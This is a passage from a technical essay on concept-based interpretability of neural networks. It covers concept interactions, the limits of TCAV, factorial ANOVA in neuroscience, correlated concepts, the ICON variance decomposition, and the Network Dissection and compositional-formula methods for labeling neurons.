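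| Neuron | Neither | Striped only | Dog only | Striped dog | Effect of stripes without a dog | Effect of stripes with a dog | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| OR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| XOR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

The interaction is different for each of the four neurons. In this example, the average sensitivity is the average of the two effects of stripes, and the interaction is the difference between them. The average of two numbers does not determine their difference, so the AND, OR and sum neurons could have the same average sensitivity.

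Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) interpret the formula geometrically in *How does this interaction affect me?*. If the four activations are plotted as heights above the corners of a square, the four points lie on a plane exactly when the interaction is zero, and the size of the interaction measures how far they are from doing so. The formula is also a coarse approximation to a second derivative, the rate at which the sensitivity to stripes changes as "dog" increases.

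In ReLU networks, however, the second derivative is useless for this purpose. The AND neuron has a constant slope on each side of the line *a* + *b* = 1, so its second derivative is zero in almost every picture. Its whole interaction of 2 comes from the jump in slope at the line. Tsang and colleagues note that this is why Integrated Hessians, an interaction method based on second derivatives, does not apply to ReLU functions. A test therefore has to change the concepts by a sizable amount.

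The sign of an interaction is easy to misread. The OR neuron's value of −2 means that the second concept adds less to its activation than it would alone, not that stripes and dogs together lower the activation. Tsang and colleagues describe the reverse case in a model that rates the sentiment of text. The words "bad" and "awful" each lower the rating, but their interaction is positive because together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects.

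The interaction also depends on where in the neuron one measures it. Before its ReLU, the AND neuron computes 2(*a* + *b* − 1), which gives −2, 0, 0 and 2 for the four combinations. The interaction there is zero, so the ReLU's threshold creates it. For the XOR neuron, no increasing transformation of the activation could remove the interaction, because stripes raise the activation when there is no dog and lower it when there is one.

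### More than two concepts

A full description of a neuron under *k* on-off concepts gives its response to each of the 2ᵏ combinations. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) likewise treats a network as a function that assigns a number to every possible set of present features. Ten concepts give 1,024 responses. Ten average effects impose ten linear conditions on these responses and leave 1,014 dimensions undetermined. TCAV scores restrict the responses even less because they keep only signs.

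One can also divide the 1,024 numbers into a baseline, 10 single-concept effects, 45 pairwise interactions and 968 interactions among three or more concepts. Testing the concepts separately measures only the 10 single-concept effects, and the other terms can change without affecting them. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) demonstrates this for two correlated on-off features by adding a pure XOR term to an additive outcome. Each feature alone accounts for 9 units of the outcome's variance with or without the XOR term, but adding the term increases the variance that the two features account for together by 3 units.

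*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes replacing scores for single concepts with sets of concepts, arguing that existing methods, including TCAV, cannot determine when several concepts are jointly necessary or sufficient for an output. It looks for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the model's behavior when everything else is erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For a picture of a striped dog, these sets would distinguish the AND neuron, which needs both concepts to keep firing, from the OR neuron, which needs only one. But if the behavior is defined only as whether the neuron fires, the sum neuron gives the same sets as the OR neuron.

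Measuring all 2ᵏ combinations soon becomes impractical as k grows, so experimenters have long used shortcuts. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five on-off choices in the training of small language models. It runs 16 of the 32 combinations: those with one choice switched on, those with three, and the one with all five. This is enough to estimate a baseline, five single effects and ten pairwise interactions separately from one another. However, each single effect is mixed with an interaction among the four other choices, and each pairwise interaction with one among the other three. The estimates are accurate only if these higher-order interactions are small, and repeating the same runs cannot separate the mixed effects.

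That assumption is risky for neurons. A simplified dog-head detector, for example, might fire only when eyes, snout, fur, tongue and ears are all present. If present is coded as +1 and absent as −1, the neuron's single-concept effects, pairwise interactions and higher-order interactions are all exactly the same size. The 16-run design would then estimate every effect at twice its true size.

Tsang and colleagues use a different shortcut. A full test of whether two features interact would check the four combinations of their presence and absence against every possible arrangement of the other features. They check only two arrangements, with all the others present and with all the others absent, so the number of evaluations grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Their method assumes that arrangements with some of the others present and some absent do not matter. A neuron that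 fires for eyes, snout and fur unless there are whiskers would violate this assumption. The method would find an interaction between eyes and whiskers, but none between eyes and snout, because fur is missing in one arrangement and whiskers are present in the other.

### Looking at sensitivities picture by picture

A defender of TCAV could answer that the information was there all along and that averaging threw it away. The AND neuron is sensitive to stripes in the pictures with strong dogs and the OR neuron in those with weak ones. An analyst who records the sensitivity for each picture can therefore split the pictures by the strength of the other concept. Splitting the example at *b* = 0.5 gives these values for stripes:

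| Neuron | Average sensitivity, weak dog | Average sensitivity, strong dog | TCAV score, weak dog | TCAV score, strong dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| OR | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The reply is correct. The average sensitivities now separate all four neurons, and the change from weak to strong dogs is 0, 1, −1 and −2, exactly half of each interaction because the average dog strength differs by only 0.5 between the two groups. The split TCAV scores separate AND from OR but not OR from XOR, because sensitivities of −2 and 0 add the same amount to the sign count. So the analyst has to keep the sizes of the sensitivities as well as split the pictures.

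Statisticians have used this approach for years. In one of Goldstein and colleagues' simulations, the outcome rises with one variable at a slope of 5 if a second variable is positive and falls at the same slope if it is negative. When they fitted a model to 1,000 simulated cases, the partial dependence plot was nearly flat, which wrongly suggested that the first variable had no effect. Drawing a separate curve for each case revealed two groups, one rising and one falling. For a model of Boston house prices, they also plotted the slope of each curve and colored the curves by the number of rooms. The predicted price tended to rise with the age of the homes in areas where homes had many rooms, and to fall with age elsewhere.

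To use this on a neuron, an analyst must already suspect the second concept and know how strong it is in each picture. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) automates part of the search by looking for splits that make the effects within each group as uniform as possible. It can split only on variables it is given, so it cannot find an unlabeled concept. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) warns that an interaction with one feature also shows up in features correlated with it, so a method of this kind may split on either. For example, if dogs and grass often appear together, a neuron's response to stripes could appear to depend on grass when it actually depends on dogs.

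Correlation between the two tested concepts is worse, because it can make an interaction appear where none exists. The additive neuron *a*² + *b*² − 1/3 has a stripe sensitivity of 2*a*, whatever the dog strength. But if stripes and dogs always have equal strength in the available pictures, those with strong dogs also have strong stripes. Splitting the pictures by dog strength then gives average stripe sensitivities of 0.5 for weak dogs and 1.5 for strong dogs, the same as for the AND neuron. To rule this out, the analyst has to compare pictures that differ in dog strength but have equally strong stripes, and a collection of photographs may contain hardly any.

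A recent method for language models comes close to the two-factor test. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measures how neurons respond to elements of Python code, such as a "for" loop. The method generates many prompts that contain the element, varies the surrounding code at the rates found in real programs, and averages the activations. It then subtracts the average for prompts in which the same word appears in another role, for example inside a comment. This gives one number per neuron and element, averaged over everything else in the prompt. But the method also logs what else each prompt contains, so an analyst could split the readings by accompanying element. One result suggests that this would be worthwhile. When Wilam changed the assumed mix of surroundings, the profile of a typical element moved by 2.34 times the distance between two independent draws of the prompts.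 Interactions between the element and its surroundings would produce such a shift.

### Crossing two variables in the brain

Neuroscientists avoid missing combinations by using a factorial design, in which they choose two variables, present every combination of their values many times and record a neuron's response on each trial. They usually analyze the responses with a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which estimates the main effect of each variable (its effect averaged over the other variable) and the interaction between them. The test statistic *F* compares the variation due to the interaction with the variation among repeats of the same combination, so a neuron without an interaction has an *F* of about 1 on average.

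In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) use the ANOVA to classify neurons as having pure, linear mixed or nonlinear mixed selectivity, based on which of these effects are statistically significant.

A significant *F* does not show how the neuron combines the two concepts, because the calculation squares the interaction and so discards its sign. If the four on-off combinations are equally common, the interaction accounts for one third of the variance of both the AND neuron and the OR neuron. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare the average responses to the four combinations.

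The experiment for which researchers coined the term "mixed selectivity" crossed three variables. Two monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember the objects and their order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three. In some blocks of trials the monkeys had to recognize the sequence, and in others they had to recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. This made 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. The researchers analyzed 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. One neuron responded mainly when either of two objects came second, but only in the recall task and only if a particular object had come first.

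They then tested what averages over one variable leave out. For each neuron, they added noise that made its average response the same in both tasks while preserving the differences among individual conditions. A test for task alone would therefore find no selective neurons. A linear decoder reading the whole population could still identify the task, with accuracy that started at chance and rose as the trial went on and the monkeys had more to remember. The same approach also recovered the identity of each object.

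The interactions also increased the number of ways a linear readout could divide the task conditions into two groups. The 24 conditions can be divided in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways, and the researchers estimated that a linear readout of enough neurons like the recorded ones could produce all of them. This means that the responses varied along 24 independent dimensions, whereas simulated neurons that each encoded a single variable gave fewer than 8. When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the number of dimensions fell, although a decoder could still identify both objects. This drop remained after the researchers subtracted the additive part of each neuron's response, but disappeared after they subtracted the nonlinear part.

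Later recordings found much less interaction. Dang and colleagues had two monkeys remember the location of a square and compare it with the location of a second square three seconds later. The researchers crossed location with order to test whether a neuron's location preference differed between the first square and the second. The interaction was significant in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7 percent) and 29 of 654 posterior parietal neurons (4.4 percent). At their significance level of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 20 and 33, so only the prefrontal count exceeded chance, by a modest amount. The average *F* for the interaction was 1.04 in prefrontal neurons and 0.88 in parietal neurons.

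The interactions also did not weaken when the monkeys made mistakes. In prefrontal neurons, the average *F* was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on mistaken ones. Dang and colleagues caution that interactions were already so rare that they could have missed a further decline. The average *F* in prefrontal neurons did rise from 0.99 to 1.15 within a session, as the monkeys learned where the stimuli tended to appear.

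Other recordings suggest the answer depends on which variables an experimenter crosses. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* found little interaction between cue location and reward size, and concluded that most neurons responding to both do so additively. But *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* found an interaction between location and delay period, along with both main effects, in 43.9 percent of the prefrontal cells it classified. That percentage excludes cells that fit none of its categories, whereas Dang and colleagues counted every neuron with enough trials.

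Johnston and colleagues hold that brain areas almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. These counts seem to conflict with that view, but they are compatible with it if many interactions are too small to detect in a limited number of trials. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity* adds that a neuron that seems selective for one variable may be a mixed neuron that nobody has tested with the right second variable.

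Tests of single variables completely miss neurons that, like the XOR example, have an interaction but no main effects. Such neurons seem to be uncommon. In the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and value, *Multidimensional Neural Selectivity in the Primate Amygdala* crossed image category with value in tests of 308 neurons. It found 51 neurons with an interaction and at least one main effect, but only 11 (3.6 percent of the total) with an interaction alone, few enough for chance to explain.

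### Crossing concepts in an artificial network

The same test is easier to run on an artificial network, because an experimenter can show it any number of pictures. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, presented 50 objects in each of 12 colors to five image classifiers. They matched the colors for brightness and saturation so that differences in response would come from hue. For each object, they measured how similar a layer's responses to the 12 colors were to one another, then compared the pattern of similarities across objects. The patterns were nearly the same in early layers and diverged in later ones. Networks with random weights showed much less of this divergence, which indicates that training increased it.

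This is evidence that image classifiers combine color and form nonlinearly, at least in their later layers. Because it covers whole layers, it does not show which units have interactions between color and form, or what kind. To find out, an analyst could apply the four-combination formula or an ANOVA to each unit's responses to the same 600 pictures.

The size and sign of the interaction would be more informative in such an analysis than its statistical significance. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* used an ANOVA and found a significant interaction between two task variables in 99.9 percent of 1,000 simulated neurons. With enough data, a significance test will detect any interaction that is not exactly zero, and a ReLU neuron that receives input from both concepts will usually have at least a small interaction.

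Taylor and Xu's design also has only one picture of each object in each color. An ordinary image classifier gives the same response to the same picture every time, so showing the pictures again would add no information. The analyst needs several different pictures of each combination to learn whether an interaction holds for red cars in general or only for one red car on a plain background.

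## Testing a long list of concepts one by one: correlated concepts and the unexplained remainder

A two-factor test requires the analyst to choose two concepts to cross. An analyst with no pair in mind could instead run a one-concept test on every concept with available pictures and list those that pass. Such a list doesn't show how the concepts combine or how much of the response they account for together. A concept can also pass merely because it often appears with another concept that matters, and the list leaves out any concept that nobody thought to test.

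When an analyst tests a long list of concepts, some may also pass by chance. Kim and colleagues correct TCAV's significance threshold for two tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.025. An analyst who tests 200 irrelevant concepts at that threshold should expect about five to pass. A stricter threshold fixes this, but it doesn't help with correlated concepts, because their association with the response is real.

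### Concepts that pass because of other concepts

A CAV is entangled with a second concept if moving along it also leads toward pictures of the second. *Explaining Explainability* demonstrates the effect on TCAV with computer-drawn shapes. One network learned from pictures in which every combination of color, shape and texture was equally likely, and another from pictures in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers of the first network. In the second network, "red" also scored high because its CAV pointed partly in the "triangle" direction. The second network probably did not rely on red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles.

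Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found the same problem with photographs. They trained CAVs for the 40 attributes labeled in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. CAVs for attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie" in pictures of men, pointed in similar directions. These were pattern CAVs, so replacing the classifier's weights with differences in averages does not solve the problem.

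For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for every bearded face and 0 for every other face, and that 40 percent of the people with neckties have beards and 10 percent of the rest do. The neuron's average activation is then 0.4 on the necktie pictures and 0.1 on the others, so its coordinate in the pattern CAV for "necktie" is positive (0.3 before scaling). If the neuron is in the CAV's own layer, its TCAV score for "necktie" is 1, the same as for "beard".

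*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) made this objection to TCAV, using cars and roads as its example, and proposed estimating the causal effect of a concept's presence instead. Drawing a necktie onto a portrait would not change the beard neuron's activation, so neckties have no causal effect on it.

### Relative and orthogonalized CAVs

Kim and colleagues expected related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to have overlapping CAVs. Relative TCAV leaves out much of this overlap. For example, a CAV that points from beards to neckties contains little of what the two sets of pictures share, such as male faces. With more than two concepts, the analyst can compare one with all the others combined, such as stripes with dotted and meshed textures.

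The result still only compares the two concepts. For the beard neuron, the average on necktie pictures minus the average on beard pictures is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which correctly favors beards. But a neuron that neckties suppress and beards do not affect would also get a negative value.

Erogullari and colleagues' own remedy is to train all the CAVs together and penalize overlap. For CAVs of length one, they minimize

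*L* = *L*(CAV) + α Σ (**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)²,

where the first term measures how well the CAVs fit their concepts and the sum runs over all pairs of different concepts. With α between about 0.0001 and 1, the CAVs in one classifier ended up almost exactly at right angles and separated their concepts slightly better on average than before. Larger values made the separation much worse. The average also hides differences between concepts. In one run "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most.

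Orthogonalized CAVs are useful for editing. When Erogullari and colleagues moved a portrait's encoding along the ordinary "necktie" CAV in an image generator, the new portrait also gained a mustache and eyeglasses. The orthogonalized CAV added the necktie and little else. They also trained a classifier to associate a timestamp with blond hair, using pictures in which a white box often appeared with the timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from the activations sharply reduced accuracy on clean pictures, while removing the orthogonalized direction worked well on pictures with and without the timestamp.

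The repair is weaker for deciding what a neuron responds to, because the training imposes the right angles between CAVs. If the network stores beards and neckties along overlapping directions, as superposition allows, the new CAVs no longer match the network's directions. Separate directions can also have overlapping effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested language models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Strengthening the direction for one concept also changed other concepts, even those only weakly correlated with it in the SAE's training data.

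### Testing each concept given the others

Another approach is to test whether a concept helps predict the output once the other concepts are known. In an example from *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024), the score for the class "dog" may rise with "stick" across a collection of pictures but be independent of "stick" among pictures with the same amount of "tail" and "paws".

The test keeps each picture's output and its values for the other concepts, but replaces its value for "stick" with a random one typical of pictures with those other values. If "stick" adds no information about the output beyond the other concepts, the altered records follow the same distribution as the real ones. The procedure bets repeatedly that the two differ, starting with a stake of 1, and a concept passes if the stake reaches 20. If there is no difference, the chance of this ever happening is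 at most 5 percent. For a list of 20 concepts, the first to pass must reach 400, the second 200, and so on, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the passing concepts to 5 percent.

Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count colored digits in a picture, which it did with over 99 percent accuracy. They made the number of green fives depend on the number of blue zeros, and the number of red threes depend on the numbers of green fives and orange threes. Blue zeros were therefore correlated with the network's count of red threes. The conditional test correctly identified them as irrelevant once the other digits were known. A linear version of the test was useless because it rejected almost every digit, including those that carried information.

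They also ran a version of the test for individual pictures and found the number of green fives important in pictures that contained orange threes and unimportant in pictures without them. An average over all pictures hides this kind of dependence. But a network that counts red threes this accurately presumably does so by using the red threes themselves. Green fives passed the test because conditioning removes only the influence of concepts on the list, and the number of red threes was not on it.

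### What a list covers and what it omits

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the decisive concept is missing from the list. They trained networks to classify hand X-rays by bone age and added a hospital tag to the training images of one age group, so that the networks learned to rely on the tag. TCAV detected this when the researchers tested "tag" as a concept. The scores for the other concepts did not differ significantly from those of a normal network, so an analyst who had not thought of the tag would have had no warning. TCAV failed to detect reliance on a blurred background even when the researchers tested for it.

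In the same study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using dog-breed classifiers. For networks that relied on an irrelevant signal, people who saw only the predictions gave a median rating of 4, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such signals. People who saw TCAV scores gave a median rating of 2 if they had been warned and 3 if they had not.

A measure of coverage would at least reveal that something is missing. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a completeness score, which measures how well the model's predictions can be recovered from a whole set of concepts. In its example, a model computes the XOR of independent concepts, each present half the time, and only a score for the whole set is informative. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends computing the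 completeness score after TCAV, since several concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one is missing.

A recent definition in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) uses the smallest error that any function of the concepts could achieve. Because the function can take any form, it can include interactions between concepts, but a low error doesn't show how much each concept contributes. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, 2022) divides a prediction into a weighted sum of labeled attributes and a remainder that depends on a small set of unlabeled features. The weighted sum gives each attribute a contribution, and the remainder can be studied separately.

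### How ICON divides a layer's variance

*ICON decomposition*, from August 2026, applies similar accounting to whole layers. Its method, ICON (short for Independent Canonical Concepts), estimates the share of a layer's variance that belongs to each concept given the others, and the share that belongs to none. It works as follows:

1. The analyst runs labeled pictures through the network and records the layer's activations. The concept labels go into a table, along with the correct answer to the network's task. The analyst rescales every neuron and every column of the table to have mean 0 and variance 1.
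2. A procedure called partial least squares finds a weighted sum of neurons and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what these sums account for and looks for another pair in what is left, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1 percent of the total.
3. Within each pair, ICON ranks the concepts by the size of their weights. It then predicts the weighted sum of neurons by linear regression, adding the concepts one at a time in that order, and credits each concept with the additional variance it explains.
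4. ICON converts these credits to shares of the layer's total variance and adds them up over the pairs. Whatever remains is the unexplained share.

In the third step, giving credit to one concept leaves less for the concepts correlated with it. If a layer responds to beards, "beard" will usually have the larger weight and enter first, which leaves little for "necktie" to explain. Including the correct answer also leaves little credit for concepts that merely correlate with it.

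### Tests of ICON

ICON's developers first tested it on simulated pictures of simple shapes. They labeled the pictures with 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the pictures. They trained 90 networks and audited each with 500 pictures and 30 of the concepts. To find a concept's true importance, they varied it in the simulator and measured what share of each layer's variance this caused. The 85 concepts that did not affect the pictures had a true importance of exactly zero.

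The researchers scaled the estimated and true shares to sum to 1 and measured error as the distance between them, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement. Two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34, compared with 0.52 for the best of seven other methods. One layer before the output, the errors were 0.22 and 0.39. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAVs and linear probes (models that predict one concept from the activations), because their scores are not shares of variance. This objection doesn't apply to the other baselines, which do measure variance.

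Most of the difference came from correlated concepts. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to the irrelevant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's estimate grew by a factor of at most 1.2. Longer lists also made the other methods worse. With all 100 concepts, their errors one layer before the output were between 0.40 and 0.85, while ICON's stayed at about 0.20.

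A second experiment tested a skin cancer classifier on an artifact absent from its training data, the round frame of a microscope lens. The researchers added the frame to melanoma pictures in nine audit sets, so that its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In all nine sets, ICON attributed less than 1 percent of the importance in the last two layers to the frame. The linear probe attributed more importance to the frame as the correlation rose, up to 12 percent. In networks that had learned to use the frame, the importance ICON attributed to it in the output layer rose with the training correlation, up to 43 percent.

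The researchers assumed that the frame had no importance for the first network because it was absent from the training pictures. This is reasonable, but they did not measure it, and an unfamiliar object can still change a network's activations. The design also favors a method that assigns shared variance to the stronger variable, because at high correlations the researchers always treated zero as the correct importance for the frame. They audited the networks that did use the frame only at a correlation of 0.30. The skin cancer tests therefore do not show whether ICON would still find a real shortcut that was almost inseparable from the diagnosis.

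In this experiment, the nine artifacts and nine diagnoses together explained about a fifth or less of the variance in every hidden layer examined. A list of artifacts that passed TCAV would not have shown how much variance was left unexplained.

### Regression on a single neuron

ICON's published tests cover layers and outputs, but we can work out from its definition what it would do with one neuron. The only possible weighted sum of neurons is then the neuron itself, so the second step produces a single pair, and each concept's weight is proportional to its correlation with the neuron. ICON becomes an ordinary linear regression in which the concepts enter in order of correlation.

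Partial R-squared is an even simpler option. The R² of a regression is the share of the neuron's variance that it explains, and *ICON decomposition* defines a concept's partial R² as the drop in R² when the analyst removes that concept and refits the regression. (Statisticians also use the name for a related ratio.) In the simulation, partial R² did as well as ICON at the network's single-number output, with an error of 0.14 compared with ICON's 0.15.

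Three neurons show how the measures differ. Suppose that the strengths of "beard" and "necktie" have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, and that nothing else affects the neurons.

| Neuron's activation | R², beard alone | R², necktie alone | Partial R², beard | Partial R², necktie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beard | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| beard + necktie | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| beard − necktie | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

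For the first neuron, partial R² is correctly 0 for "necktie", but it is only 0.64 for "beard" because neckties could have predicted the other 0.36. For the second neuron, the separate R² values add up to 1.6 and the partial ones to 0.4, although the two concepts together explain all of the variance. ICON would assign 0.8 to whichever concept happened to correlate slightly more with the neuron in the sample and 0.2 to the other, even though the neuron depends equally on both. Its developers acknowledge that the data do not determine how to divide shared variance between concepts, so they chose a convention that keeps false positives low. For the third neuron, one-by-one testing makes both concepts look weak because their effects partly cancel.

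Neuroscientists already analyze single neurons in this way. *Cell-type-specific representation of spatial context in the rat prefrontal cortex* found that the variance explained by each variable separately added up to more than the full regression explained, and switched to removing one variable at a time. *Layer 5 Intratelencephalic Neurons in the Motor Cortex Stably Encode Skilled Movement* reports both measures, treating the fit of a group of variables alone as the group's maximum contribution and the loss in fit from removing the group as its minimum. These bounds make sense when variables mainly duplicate one another, but for the third neuron in the table, the "maximum" (0.2) is lower than the "minimum" (0.8).

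Strong correlations also make the regression's coefficients imprecise. *Mesoscale functional architecture in medial posterior parietal cortex* checks for this with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² now measures how well the other variables predict a given variable. The factor was between 1.5 and 4.1 for the main task variables, which is low enough for ordinary regression according to the paper. Two concepts with a correlation of 0.6 have a factor of about 1.6, and the microscope frame and melanoma, at their highest correlation of 0.94, have a factor of about 8.6.

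The result at the output suggests that multiple regression may be enough for one unit, but a hidden neuron can be harder. A layer's partial R² is the average across its neurons, and in the layer just before the output it had an error of 0.39. It needed about 5,000 pictures to match the accuracy ICON reached with far fewer. Chance probably explains much of the gap. In 500 pictures, 30 irrelevant concepts will together appear to explain about 6 percent of a neuron's variance, which matters if the real concepts explain only 10 or 20 percent. ICON reduces this noise by pooling neurons, which is impossible with only one. An analyst studying a single hidden neuron therefore needs thousands of labeled pictures, a short list of concepts, or a sparse regression that keeps only a few concepts.

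Both methods are also linear, so they miss interactions unless the analyst adds them. If the four combinations of "striped" and "dog" are equally common, a regression on the two concepts gives the AND and OR neurons the same R² values and explains none of the variance in the XOR neuron's activation. The analyst can tell from the remainder that the description is incomplete, but not whether it lacks a concept or a combination of concepts already on the list. Adding the product of "striped" and "dog" as a third variable would account for all three neurons. But with 100 concepts, there are 4,950 such products for pairs alone.

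## Describing a neuron by a logical formula of concepts

An analyst can search for a logical formula, such as "water AND NOT blue", that is true where a neuron fires and false elsewhere. This avoids having to add combinations of concepts to a regression by hand. These search methods developed from Network Dissection, which gives each neuron a single label.

### One label per neuron

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare the places in an image where a unit fires with the places where a concept appears. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, whose labels mark where each of about 1,200 objects, parts, materials, colors and other concepts appears. For each unit, they find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all image positions. They then enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the region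 above the threshold. The score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU), computed from areas added up over the images:

IoU = (area where the unit fires and the concept is present) / (area where the unit fires, the concept is present, or both)

If a unit fires on 100 pixels, a concept covers 200, and the two overlap on 50, the IoU is 50/250 = 0.2. The unit is labeled with the concept that has the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

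Two results from Bau and colleagues suggest that these labels are meaningful. In the last convolutional layer of the image classifier AlexNet, people accepted 71 percent of the labels for interpretable neurons, compared with 91 percent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. The researchers also rotated the last layer's axes at random, which preserves all of its information, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. The neurons' own axes therefore match nameable concepts far better than arbitrary directions do.

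### How many concepts one label can hide

Bau and colleagues note that one unit might detect several concepts, but they keep only the top-ranked label. Suppose a neuron fires exactly where any of *k* concepts is present, and that the concepts never overlap and each covers an area *A*. For any one of them, the intersection is *A* and the union is *kA*, so

IoU = *A*/(*kA*) = 1/*k*.

The disjunction "concept 1 OR concept 2 OR ... OR concept *k*" covers exactly the area where the neuron fires, so its IoU is 1.

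With a cutoff of 0.04, this neuron counts as a detector of a single concept for any *k* up to 24, because the IoU must exceed the cutoff and is exactly 0.04 at *k* = 25. A "dog detector" could therefore respond just as well to 23 other concepts. If the areas are unequal, the best IoU is the largest concept's share of the total, so a neuron could be labeled with a concept that covers only 5 percent of the area, no matter how many smaller concepts make up the rest.

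The example detectors for houses, dogs and trains on Bau and colleagues' project page score much higher than the cutoff, with IoUs of 0.142, 0.216 and 0.293. Even the highest is below the 0.33 that a neuron responding perfectly to three equal concepts would score on any one of them. But a low IoU doesn't prove that a neuron responds to several concepts. A neuron that fires on every dog's face and nowhere else might cover a quarter of the area labeled "dog", which gives an IoU of 0.25, the same as for a neuron that responds perfectly to four equal concepts.

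A different ratio separates these two cases. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) uses "activation coverage", the share of the neuron's firing area (where it fires most strongly) that the label covers. It is 1 for the dog-face neuron and 0.25 for the neuron with four concepts. In the last layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognize scenes, Network Dissection's labels averaged 0.14.

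*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the cutoff of 0.04 surprisingly low, objects that nobody explained it, and adds that even in the most interpretable network only a small fraction of units exceed it. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That is a good defense of their main use of the method, comparing networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what one unit does.

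### Searching for a formula

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaces the single label with a formula. "A AND B" covers the area where both concepts are present, "A OR B" covers the area where at least one is present, and "NOT A" covers everything outside A. The score is still the IoU between the formula's area and the area where the neuron fires. For example, one unit in ResNet-18 matches "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

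Trying every formula would take too long. With 1,105 concepts and three ways of attaching each new one (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas with three different concepts (1,105 × 1,104 × 1,103 × 3²). Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search. They score each concept on its own and keep the best ten. They then attach every concept to each of these in all three ways, keep the best ten results, and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length.

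Across the 512 units of ResNet-18's last convolutional layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, a 68 percent increase. For example, Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, excludes football fields and railings, and has an IoU of 0.17. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, which seems much more plausible for a scene classifier than a bullring detector.

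Formulas can also capture a real dependence between concepts. Mu and Andreas applied the method to a language model that judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron's formula includes the condition that the first sentence contains "man" and the second does not. Neither half of this condition alone would describe the neuron well.

Mu and Andreas also report weak evidence that units in ResNet-18 are specialized, namely that no two units had the same ten-concept formula. There are so many possible formulas that even two units that behave almost identically would usually receive different ones. Mu and Andreas compare this result with single labels, where 15 units shared the label "pool table" and only 42 percent of the labels belonged to a single unit.

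### Disjunctions without a word

A formula joined by OR may describe several unrelated concepts or one concept that the dataset has no word for. To find out which, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand. They judged that 40 of them (31 percent) were polysemantic. The other 88 fell into three groups:

- 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as kinds of towers or things found in bathrooms.
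- 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated although the images had something in common. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, describes a unit that responds to vertical rails, and Broden has no label for those.
- 10 had formulas of the form "A AND NOT B", like the one for water that isn't blue.

Someone who read only the formulas would probably also have called the 28 units in the second group polysemantic, which would raise the share of polysemantic units from 31 to 53 percent. A person therefore has to look at the images as well as the formula to tell whether a neuron has one meaning or several.

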